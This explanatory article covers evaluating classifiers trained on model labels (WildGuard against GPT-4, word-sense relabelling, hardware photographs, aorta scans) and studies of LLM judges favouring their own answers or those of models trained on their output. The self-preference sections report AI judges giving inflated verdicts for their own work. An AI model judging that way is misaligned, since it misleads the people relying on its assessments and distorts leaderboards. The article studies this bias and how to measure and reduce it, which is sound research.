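The test set, WildGuardTest, has only human labels. Three people labelled each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs, and the majority decided each label. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers), was 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.50 for response harm and 0.72 for refusal. The researchers dropped any label on which no two people agreed. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100. Unlike direct prompts, adversarial prompts disguise a request to get it past a model's safeguards.

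| Task | Test | WildGuard | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | WildGuardTest, all | 88.9 | 87.9 | +1.0 |
| | WildGuardTest, adversarial | 85.5 | 81.6 | +3.9 |
| | WildGuardTest, direct | 91.7 | 93.4 | −1.7 |
| | Average of five public benchmarks | 86.1 | 84.6 | +1.5 |
| Harmful responses | WildGuardTest | 75.4 | 77.3 | −1.9 |
| | Average of four public benchmarks | 82.4 | 82.0 | +0.4 |
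| Refusals | WildGuardTest | 88.6 | 92.4 | −3.8 |
| | XSTest-Resp | 92.8 | 98.1 | −5.3 |

WildGuard scored higher than the model that labelled its training data on harmful prompts, about the same on harmful responses and clearly lower on refusals. With about 1,750 prompts in the test, a one-point lead could easily be due to chance. The 3.9-point lead on about 800 adversarial prompts is less likely to be due to chance.

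The results only partly fit the arithmetic. GPT-4's refusal labels were its best, so a student had the least room to improve on them, and WildGuard did score below GPT-4 on refusals. But GPT-4's response-harm labels were its worst, and WildGuard gained little there either. GPT-4's errors on responses may have been mostly systematic, in which case WildGuard learned to repeat them. Or many of the 18% may be cases on which people disagree and no classifier can predict the vote, rather than errors. A kappa of 0.50 makes the second explanation plausible, but the scores don't show which is correct.

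### A recheck that only GPT-4 could trigger

After the vote, Rao and colleagues ran a prompted GPT-4 over the test set and inspected by hand the items where its label differed from the human label. This probably made the answer key more accurate, but because there are only two possible labels, every change this check can make moves the key towards GPT-4's labels.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 items, the human majority label is wrong on 60. GPT-4 gets 45 of these right and makes the same mistake as the majority on the other 15. A flawless recheck of the items where GPT-4 and the majority disagree corrects the 45, raising GPT-4's score by 4.5 points. The other 15 are not rechecked, so GPT-4 keeps its credit for them and any rival that gets them right still loses points. The answer key now has 15 errors instead of 60, but all 15 favour GPT-4. A tired reviewer who sometimes sides with GPT-4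 when the majority was right would add more errors in GPT-4's favour.

This works against WildGuard when it is compared with GPT-4, because GPT-4 gains a point on every label that changes, while WildGuard gains only where it agreed with GPT-4. WildGuard's wins on harmful prompts are therefore, if anything, a little more credible. The effect may be the opposite when WildGuard is compared with other guard models, because it learned partly from GPT-4 and is more likely than they are to share GPT-4's answer on a changed item. But that can hardly explain its whole lead over them, since the best of the other open models scored 78.5 on WildGuardTest's prompts, more than ten points below WildGuard.

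*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a recheck of this kind can move scores. The task is to decide which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. Three lexicographers independently reviewed 363 of a test's 4,917 human-labelled items, chosen because at least six of eight GPT-5.5 configurations disagreed with the label. The lexicographers did not know which sense the old key or any model had given. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items.

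On the items that remained, GPT-5.5's score rose from 91.8% to 95.6%, while three older systems that are not language models of this kind gained between 0.4 and 0.7 points. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours language models. They argue that most of the gain is real, because Claude Fable 5, which came out after they had selected the items, gained 3.3 points from the same corrections. The corrections are therefore unlikely to merely reflect GPT-5.5's quirks. Errors that GPT-5.5, Claude and the old key all share could still remain, since nobody reviewed those. People could estimate how many there are by rechecking a random sample of the undisputed items.

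### What a fair baseline needs

Even with a perfect key, a student can beat its annotator for reasons other than better judgement.

People who label a test follow written rules, and these differ from test to test, for example on whether declining half of a request counts as a refusal. The student was trained on tens of thousands of examples of how its makers apply their rules, while the prompted model has only an instruction. WildGuardTest comes from the same synthetic data as much of WildGuard's training set, so WildGuard, unlike GPT-4, was trained on examples that use this test's definitions. Rao and colleagues warn that guard models built around other definitions of harm may score lower on their test for the same reason.

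In their results, BeaverDam, a guard model released with the BeaverTails dataset, scored 89.9 on BeaverTails' own test, against GPT-4's 86.1. On HarmBench, whose responses include replies to adversarial prompts, BeaverDam scored 58.4 and GPT-4 again scored 86.1. Some of BeaverDam's drop probably comes from the unfamiliar kind of prompt, but a reader who saw only the first result would have concluded that it was the better judge of harm.

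Whether this kind of practice is unfair depends on the claim. A company that wants a filter for its own rules should want a student trained on those rules. But a claim that the student recognises harm better than GPT-4 in general needs tests that somebody else designed, so WildGuard's 1.5-point average lead on the public prompt benchmarks is stronger evidence for that claim than its lead on its own test set.

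Cutoffs can also produce a gap. Suppose a test has 100 harmful messages, and a prompted model flags 60 of them along with 5 harmless ones. Its F1 is 0.73. If it were also told to flag borderline cases, it might catch 80 and wrongly flag 20, which would raise its F1 to 0.80 with no change to the model itself. A comparison therefore favours the classifier when researchers choose its best cutoff but take the prompted model's first yes or no. WildGuard and GPT-4 both answer in words, so neither has an explicit cutoff, but the mix of harmful and harmless examples in WildGuard's training data works somewhat like one.

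Changing the prompt can shift a model's score by about as much as the student leads discussed here. Philippov and colleagues compared a minimal prompt with a richer one that added surrounding sentences, synonyms and other details, while holding each model's reasoning effort fixed. The richer prompt raised GPT-5.5's score by 1.0 point and Claude Opus 4.8's by 2.4. More reasoning helped weak models much more than strong ones. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, GPT-5 Nano gained 7.3 points and GPT-5.5 gained 0.6. Asking two Gemma models for a structured reply instead of a bare number lowered their scores by about a point each. These figures come from a different task, but a better prompt could erase a student's lead of one or two points over a prompted baseline.

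Rao and colleagues compared the models more carefully than many do, tuning both to some extent. They tried various prompts for GPT-4 and kept the best, and they tried several base models and learning rates for WildGuard.

The result can also depend on which version of the labelling model the student is compared with. "GPT-4" covers many versions, and WildGuard was compared with gpt-4-0125-preview, which newer models have long since overtaken. JudgeLM, for example, led GPT-4 by almost nine points on PandaLM's human-labelled test. The two nearly tied when Huang and colleagues ran a newer GPT-4, though differences in the prompt may have contributed.

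A fair baseline gets the same written rules as the human labellers, plus some labelled examples if the student had thousands. The researchers choose its prompt, reasoning effort and cutoff on items outside the test, and put as much work into this as into the student. They report the model's exact version and the date they ran it. If the annotator is no longer a leading model, they add one that is, because beating an outdated model doesn't help readers choose a system today. They also report the uncertainty of the difference between the two systems on the same items, which is more informative than two separate scores. If the provider allows it, the strongest check is to train the annotator on the student's data, since this removes the student's advantage of having learned the test's conventions.

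### When model labels beat human ones

Human training labels aren't necessarily better than a model's. Systems for choosing word senses usually train on SemCor, a collection of 226,036 words in context that people labelled. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all of it for $866, and the new labels differed from the human ones 21.3% of the time. They then retrained three systems from 2020 and 2021, changing only the training labels, and scored them on two tests that people had labelled before GPT-5.5 existed.

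| System | Original test, human training labels | Original test, GPT-5.5 training labels | Corrected test, human training labels | Corrected test, GPT-5.5 training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7% | 81.1% | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| ESCHER | 79.6% | 82.4% | 79.3% | 84.8% |
| ConSeC | 81.6% | 84.1% | 82.3% | 87.6% |

(The corrected test is a 2022 revision of the original, made by a linguist.)

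All three students that learned GPT-5.5's changes to SemCor did better on tests that people labelled. This suggests they didn't just learn to imitate GPT-5.5, because they should have done worse if its changes were mostly quirks. Relabelling with Gemma 4 31B cost $155 and brought similar gains, so the result doesn't depend on using GPT-5.5 as the annotator.

The likely reason is a systematic error in SemCor's human labels. WordNet, the dictionary behind the task, lists each word's senses with the most common first, and SemCor's labellers seem to have chosen the first sense too often. GPT-5.5 cut the first sense's share of the labels from 73.7% to 68.1%. The retrained systems improved by 12 to 18 points on test items whose correct sense was not the first one listed, and lost between half a point and about three points on the rest. Averaging would not have removed this bias from the old students,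 because nearly all their training data shared it.

None of the retrained students beat GPT-5.5, which scored 91.8% on a slightly smaller version of the corrected test, about four points above the best student. A student can still be the better choice because it costs far less. Philippov and colleagues also trained a newer small model on the GPT-5.5 labels. It scored 87.4% on the corrected test and costs about 13 cents per million words, compared with $10,700 for GPT-5.5 at its highest setting.

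### When they hold the student back

The result went the other way for photographs of data-centre hardware. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5, an open Alibaba model that reads images, to sort about 300,000 training photographs into 24 kinds of part, such as hard drives and network cards, plus "none" for everything else. People labelled the test set of nearly 10,000 photographs.

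Qwen scored 66.2% against the human labels, and five student classifiers trained on its labels scored between 63.5% and 65.0%. The best student repeated some of Qwen's confusions, such as mistaking network cards for RAID cards (which manage groups of drives), and added others. The students beat Qwen on images that people marked "none", recognising 33% to 37% of them against Qwen's 22%. This looks like random errors averaging out, but the test's design exaggerates the students' advantage, because the researchers drew most of the test images from those that Qwen had placed in one of the 24 classes. Most of the images that people then marked "none" were therefore bound to be Qwen's mistakes.

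These scores look low partly because the task is hard even for people. When two people labelled the same image, they agreed 74% of the time. For comparison, Lobandi and colleagues also ran Gemma 3 27B, which had labelled none of the data, with the same prompt and settings as Qwen. It scored 59.8%.

They then measured how much the student would gain from better labels. They divided the test images into five parts, trained a finished student further on four parts and scored it on the fifth, rotating until they had covered every image. Each round used about 7,800 images. Human labels raised the student's score from 64.1% to 68.9%, while Qwen's labels on the same images lowered it to 62.6%. The difference of 6.2 points (95% interval 5.4 to 7.0) comes from the labels alone, since the images and the training recipe were the same.

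The student's 6.2-point lead may come partly from learning the labellers' habits, not just from better judgement about hardware. The same small group of people labelled both the extra training images and the images used for scoring. However, the labellers saw Qwen's suggestions while they worked, which probably pulled their labels towards Qwen's and narrowed the gap.

More labels from Qwen helped much less than human labels did. A student trained on 5% of the data scored 56.9% on the human labels, one trained on 25% scored 63.0%, and one trained on all of it scored 64.3%. Quadrupling the data from 25% to the full set added 1.3 points, while 7,800 human labels added 4.8. The students' scores against Qwen's labels kept rising, from about equal to their scores on the human labels at 5% of the data to about seven points higher with all of it. This is what one would expect if more data first averages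 out Qwen's random errors and then mostly teaches the student its systematic ones.

Memorised labels add to the same gap. Lobandi and colleagues normally kept near-copies of test images, such as the same photograph resized, out of the training data. When they put the near-copies back, the student's score rose by 3.0 points against Qwen's labels and by less than 0.1 against human labels. The student had memorised Qwen's labels for the near-copies, which helped only when the test measured agreement with Qwen.

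The loss was larger on medical scans. *TAURUS* (Hu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that outlines the aorta, the body's main artery, in CT scans. In its first version, a rule-based program drew the outlines and a language model reviewed them. Segmentation models trained on the resulting labels scored 0.70 on one dataset and 0.52 on another, where 1 means perfect overlap with the human outlines. When trained on human labels, they scored 0.98 and 0.80.

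The first version made mistakes that training can't average out. On 17 of the 98 scans in one dataset, the file's orientation data contradicted the anatomy, and the program placed the aorta on the spine. In another dataset, it sometimes missed the bulge of an aneurysm. The language model's review fixed little of this, so the result is better evidence about labels from a crude program inspected by a frontier model than about labels from the frontier model itself. Hu and Sharma later built a much better version, at a model cost of $1.22 a scan, but they haven't yet tested its labels as training data.

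It would help if a model could identify which of its labels to discard, but in the first version it mostly couldn't. The reviewing model could flag a scan as needing a human. On two of the six datasets, where failures were severe, these flags separated bad labels from acceptable ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.85. On the other four, the AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, not far from chance.

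### Telling whether a student has reached its cap

Model labels are good enough when they contain few systematic errors, or at least fewer than the labels that would replace them. GPT-5.5's labels met this condition when compared with SemCor's, but Qwen's labels for the hardware photographs did not when compared with fresh human labels. Model labels may also be good enough when the realistic alternative is hardly any relevant data. A classifier trained on nine existing collections of electronic waste scored 31.5% on Lobandi and colleagues' test, less than half the score achieved by training on the Qwen-labelled photographs, mainly because those collections contain little data-centre hardware.

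A team can look for the cap by training its student on growing portions of the data and scoring each version against both human labels and the annotator's. If both scores are still rising, more model labels are probably worth buying. If only agreement with the annotator is rising, the student has learned most of what it can about the task from the annotator's labels, and the money is better spent on human labels for the kinds of item the annotator gets wrong. For the hardware photographs, those are parts and devices that resemble one of the 24 classes but belong to none of them. Qwen put 1,605 of the 2,061 images that people marked "none" into one of the classes, and every such image in the training data trains the student to make the same mistake.

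## How far judges favour their own answers

When each item has one right label, human labels are enough to compare models. For free text, such as summaries or medical advice, researchers often ask a judge model which of two answers is better instead. If the judge wrote one of the answers, it may pick that one regardless of quality.

A judge may also pick its own answer because that answer is better. Frontier models usually write better answers than the systems they are compared with, so a fair judge would often choose the frontier model's answer. Self-preference is the part of a judge's preference for its own answers that their quality doesn't justify. Measuring it requires a standard of quality that doesn't come from the judge, such as a program that checks the answers, human votes or the verdicts of other models.

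Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 prompts, and its own answer is better on 70 of them. It picks its own answer on 66 of those 70 and on 14 of the other 30, which gives it a win rate of 80% instead of the true 70%. The 10-point gap is the 14 prompts where it wrongly picked its own answer minus the 4 where it wrongly picked the rival's.

A study of this judge could report that it picks its own answer 80% of the time, that it overstates its win rate by 10 points, or that it picks its own answer on 47% of the prompts where that answer is worse. Researchers have used all three as measures of self-preference.

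### Do judges recognise their own writing?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) introduced the idea that models favour their own text because they recognise it, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. They then asked each model to choose the better of two summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model, and in a separate prompt to identify its own. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

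People preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries by a much wider margin, so quality could explain only part of its preference.

To test whether recognition caused the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. Training on 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%. Across the trained versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear.

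Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The training also made the models more confident in their pairwise choices. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. The researchers treat this as evidence for the link, but a third property, such as how decisive a model is, could also raise or lower both scores together. They add that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it.

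### How much of the preference is deserved

Summaries have no correct answer to check against. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and coding tasks, because a program can mark them. Eleven openly downloadable models each judged their own answers against those of the same seven opponents. The main measures use only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

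When the strongest models chose their own answers, they were usually right to do so. When Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters, picked its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was the correct one 97% of the time. For a Llama model of similar size, the figure was 95%. On the other two tests, the figures for these models were between 81% and 89%.

When the same Qwen model got a maths problem wrong and its opponent got it right, it still picked its own answer 86% of the time. The two results are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose that, in 1,000 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the model's answer is correct in 960 and it picks that answer in 940 of them. In the other 40 pairs, it picks its own wrong answer 34 times, or 85% of the time. Then 940 of its 974 votes for itself, or 96.5%, are correct.

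Stronger models tended to have higher rates of this second kind, which Chen and colleagues call harmful self-preference. But the measure can't distinguish favouritism from poor judging. A judge that chose at random would pick its own wrong answer half the time without any favouritism. A model that has failed a problem is also likely to have trouble recognising a correct solution, even when another model wrote the wrong one.

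### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this problem. It works as follows:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer was wrong, or worse than a reference model's. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the probability that it votes for its own.
2. Find another model that also failed on this question. Put that model's answer in place of the judge's, change nothing else, and record the probability that the judge votes for it. If several models failed, average the results.
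3. Subtract the second probability from the first, average the differences over all the questions, and test whether the result is above zero.

The judge wrote neither answer in the second step, so self-preference cannot explain any votes for the worse answer there. Only the votes for the worse answer in the first step beyond the number in the second count as self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with the control added, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, for a total of 37,448 comparisons. On average, poor judging on hard items accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have measured. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

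The table shows some of the results for individual judges. The first two columns of figures give the average probability that a judge votes for the inferior answer. The second of these is calculated by subtraction from the values the researchers report.

| Judge and test | Judge's own inferior answer | Another model's inferior answer | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
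| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple choice | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, coding | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple choice | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended prompts | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, open-ended prompts | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

(The 54.1% for Qwen2.5-72B on maths is well below Chen and colleagues' 86%. One study averaged vote probabilities and the other counted final verdicts, which may explain part of the difference.)

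The remaining bias is concentrated in certain judges. On the multiple-choice test, 7 of the 11 judges still showed a significant bias, compared with only two on maths, both large Qwen models. The surplus for Qwen2.5 models on the multiple-choice test grew steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. These results are based on few items, because strong models make few mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 wrong answers in the maths comparison and 50 in the multiple-choice one.

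An average reduction can hide judges that still favour their own answers. The average on the maths test was 99%, but that includes a 63% reduction for Qwen2.5-72B and a 118% reduction for Llama-3.3-70B, whose surplus fell below zero. Llama's bias against its own answers offsets Qwen's remaining bias in the average, but doesn't help a team that uses Qwen as its judge.

GPT-4's negative result on summaries may simply reflect better replacement summaries, which came from later models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-5 had marked both GPT-4's summary and the replacement as worse than the reference, but one could still be much better than the other. Such differences in quality are less of a problem where answers are right or wrong, although some wrong answers are more persuasive than others. As a check, the researchers used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the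 judge, and then only replacements from models of similar overall accuracy. The results were consistent with the main ones, but more uncertain.

The control also leaves out a bias that matters in practice. Kim and colleagues found in leaderboard data that models often make the same mistakes. If a judge and a second model give the same wrong answer, the judge may vote for it whichever of them wrote it. The surplus is then zero, which is correct if the question is whether authorship matters. But on a leaderboard, the judge and every model that resembles it still gain an unfair advantage over a system that answered correctly.

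### Three studies that still find a bias

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models prefer their own answers to others of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 open-ended prompts, and two models outside that group, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. The researchers measured how often each model picked its own answer over an equal one in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it picked a given answer when two other models had written the pair.

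Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed no clear bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of equal pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

"Equal" is a loose term here, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on the average answer, more than twice the margin that defined a tie. The baseline also corrects only for a judge's indecision, although Yang and colleagues present it as removing general tastes, such as a liking for long answers. Either answer in a third-party pair can serve as the given one, so on average the baseline is half the share of pairs in which the judge gives a consistent verdict. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them would therefore still appear to favour itself.

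Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied rubrics, in which a judge gives a yes or no on each of several criteria. Their first two tests use criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a test. They measured how often the judge wrongly passed answers that failed a criterion, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

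On code, GPT-5's ratio was 20, compared with 6 for the open model GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, so it rarely passed other models' failures, and dividing by such a small rate can make the ratio large. On the instruction-following test, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and the difference was significant for two of the twelve judges.

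A strong model's failures may be harder to spot than a weak model's, which would raise the ratio without any favouritism. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the answers by how accurately all twelve judges had marked them and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups with a usable figure. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group and 2.0 in the next hardest, and neither figure was clearly different from 1. Hard cases therefore probably explain much of its overall ratio.

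The third test was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics that often call for judgement. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points higher out of 100 than a panel of five models did, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points higher. But the two Llama judges were less likely to wrongly pass their own answers than those of unrelated models. These figures measure how far a judge departs from the panel, which could itself be wrong, since no physicians' verdicts were included.

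In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. For each answer, they compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven.

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was smaller in simulated patient consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on conversation length. Random errors alone can't produce this result, because a judge that ranked answers at random would on average place its own no higher than other models' answers.

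The study also shows that simpler measures can mislead. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but the other judges also put Claude Opus 5 first overall. Qwen3.5 122B ranked its own above only 30.2%, but the other judges placed those answers even lower. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of its competitors' answers. Unlike ranks, scores depend on how strict a judge is overall.

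This design can't establish whether GPT-5.6 Sol or the other seven judges are right about its answers. If GPT-5.6 Sol detected clinical strengths in its answers that the others missed, the higher ranking it gave them would be deserved. Ansari and colleagues have not yet completed a blinded review by physicians.

### Whether the results conflict

The findings of Roytburg and colleagues and of Pombal and colleagues mostly don't conflict. Roytburg and colleagues' 90% is an average that includes many small models from 2024, and they too found surpluses of around 20 points in some larger ones. The two studies use similar controls, which compare a judge's errors on its own failures with its errors on other models' failures. The most extreme ratio in the newer study, by Pombal and colleagues, is GPT-5's, and Roytburg and colleagues did not test that model as a judge.

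A judge may rank its own answer higher than other judges do because something in the text marks it as its own, or because it favours certain traits, such as citing many sources, in both its writing and its judging. The medical study compares the judge's rankings with those of other judges, so it counts both effects. The other two studies also count both, to a lesser degree. The distinction hardly matters for a leaderboard, because the judge's answers gain either way. It matters more to anyone trying to remove the bias, since disguising the author won't help if the judge prefers that kind of answer.

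Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether models favour their own choices when there is no written text to judge. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's choices on a seven-point scale. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection half the time, against 10% by chance. Yet after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, the models rated their own choices only 0.003 points higher. That figure excludes two judges that hardly distinguished between selections, giving one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time on every criterion. The result fits the view that the bias in ordinary comparisons comes largely from the text, though choosing from a list is very different from answering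 a medical question.

Some results still conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own answers in Yang and colleagues' equal-quality pairs, but in Pombal and colleagues' tests it favoured them on coding and showed no clear bias on instruction-following. The two studies used different tasks and different controls, so it is hard to say which explains the conflict. A team can't assume that a judge's self-preference measured in one study applies to another kind of task.

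### Hiding names and rewriting answers

Hiding which model wrote each answer did not reduce judges' bias towards their own answers in a test by Ansari and colleagues. They repeated their ranking on 200 questions with the model's name attached to each answer. Judges ranked their own answers 1.24 places higher than other judges did when the names were hidden, and 1.15 places higher when they were visible.

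Other kinds of label have a larger effect. Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Judges scored selections labelled as their own 0.43 points higher, whoever had made them. In a repeat with research proposals, they again scored work labelled as their own higher, by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. In Panickssery and colleagues' earlier experiment, swapping the labels reversed GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's preferences on one of two sets of news articles but made no clear difference on the other.

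A possible reason for the contrast is that a model may not recognise a version name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Hiding authorship is easy and prevents the second problem. But the main medical results, including the bias of 1.22 places, come from judges that were never shown a name, so blind judging alone does not rule out self-preference.

If judges can recognise their own answers from the text, researchers can try to disguise it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer questions about long stories and articles and explain their choices. Each model then judged its own answers against those of the others. Before the judging, a separate Llama model replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. This made judges less likely to recognise their own answers and less likely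 to pick those answers when they were wrong. People who compared 500 original and altered answers found them equal in quality.

Mahbub and Feng went further and had each judge paraphrase its opponent's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. Judges then picked their own wrong answers more often than before any rewriting, which suggests that style isn't the only cause of the bias. Their explanation is that once the style is the same, the judge chooses the answer whose content it agrees with, usually its own. Paraphrasing can't remove that agreement without changing what the answer says.

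The synonym result may also overstate how much self-preference there was to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to this reading task, only one of the three judges they tested, Llama 4 Scout, still favoured its own wrong answers, by 6.5 points. The other two were more likely to vote for another model's wrong answer than for their own.

Changing the judge's instructions has brought mixed results. Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced the bias of strongly biased judges by 31.5% on average. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length first. With the replacement control, however, reasoning raised Qwen2.5-14B's surplus on maths from −2.8 points to 18.4, while lowering it for some other judges.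 Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning effort on their instruction-following test. Having another company's model regrade the answers is more direct than any of these changes.

### When the judge's own answers are the fixed opponent

In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo judges every challenger against its own stored answers. Using one fixed opponent means that a new challenger needs only one comparison per prompt, rather than one against each earlier model. It also means that any self-preference in GPT-4 Turbo affects every result on the leaderboard.

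The benchmark already corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers, another bias, which meant developers could raise a model's win rate by making it wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) introduced the correction, which *RainbowPO* summarises. A logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the prompt, the challenger and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected win rate is the regression's prediction with the effect of length removed. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

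Self-preference is convenient to express in log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up effects. The log-odds of a win rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above and negative below. If the judge favours its own answers by a constant amount on this scale, every challenger's log-odds of beating them fall by that amount.

In Mahbub and Feng's reading task, DeepSeek-V3 should have won 66% of its comparisons, according to the correct answers, but gave itself 73%. That is a bonus of about 0.33 in log-odds. The table uses a slightly larger penalty of 0.4 for the challenger, which is only illustrative because none of the studies above measured GPT-4 Turbo's self-preference on AlpacaEval.

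| Challenger's true win rate | True log-odds | Log-odds after the penalty | Win rate the judge reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | −1.79 | 14% |
| 40% | −0.41 | −0.81 | 31% |
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.40 | 40% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.99 | 73% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.80 | 86% |

The penalty lowers a challenger's win rate by about ten points in the middle of the range and by less towards the ends. A challenger that equals GPT-4 Turbo therefore appears to lose clearly, and a reported win rate of 45% would correspond to a true one of 55%. This makes claims that a new model "matches" or "beats" the baseline the most vulnerable to error. If the judge disfavours its own answers, as nine models did in Yang and colleagues' tests, challengers look better than they are.

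The same penalty applies to every challenger, so it doesn't change their order in the table. The high rank correlation with human votes is therefore no evidence against self-preference, because it would be just as high if every win rate were ten points too low. The length correction can't reveal the penalty either. GPT-4 Turbo is the opponent in every comparison, so the regression can't distinguish a constant penalty from slightly weaker challengers.

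Even a constant penalty can change the order of challengers if their chances of winning vary by different amounts between prompts. The table assumes that each challenger has the same chance of winning on every prompt. Suppose that is true of one challenger, whose chance is 52.5%, while a second has a 95% chance on half the prompts and a 5% chance on the other half, averaging 50%. A penalty of 0.4 barely affects prompts where the outcome is nearly certain, so it lowers the first challenger to 43% but the second only to 48%, which puts the weaker challenger ahead.

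The order is much easier to change when one challenger also has a bonus, for example because its developers trained it on the judge's output. Suppose two challengers have true win rates of 60% and 55%. If both receive the penalty of 0.4 in log-odds, they score 50% and 45%. If the second also has a bonus of 0.4, the bonus cancels its penalty, and it scores 55% against the better model's 50%. A bonus of just over 0.2 would be enough to put it ahead, because the true win rates differ by about that much in log-odds.

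## How judges favour models trained on their output

Suppose a team trains a small chat model on answers written by GPT-4o, then asks GPT-4o whether the small model's answers are better than a rival's. Although GPT-4o wrote neither answer, the small model has learned GPT-4o's style along with its knowledge, including how it opens an answer and when it uses a list. If GPT-4o favours that style when judging, it will rate the small model's answers more highly for reasons unrelated to their quality.

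Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They count a judge as related to the annotator if the two are the same model, if one was made by further training the other or by training on the other's output, or if both belong to the same model family.

### Six students and a leakage score

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, separately on each set of answers, producing six student models. They used versions of the base models that had not been trained to follow instructions, because the instruction-tuned versions might already have learned from another model's output. The three models that wrote the training answers then judged students that shared a base model against each other, using the 500 questions of Arena-Hard (a benchmark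 of difficult prompts) and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0.

Call the annotators A and B, and write W(A, B) for the win rate that judge B gives the student of A. The preference leakage score is calculated in two steps:

average for A's student = (W(A, A) + W(A, B)) / 2

score = ½ × [(W(A, A) − average for A's student) / average for A's student + (W(B, B) − average for B's student) / average for B's student]

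If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge's student 40%, each student averages 50%. The 60% is 20% above that average, so the score is 20%.

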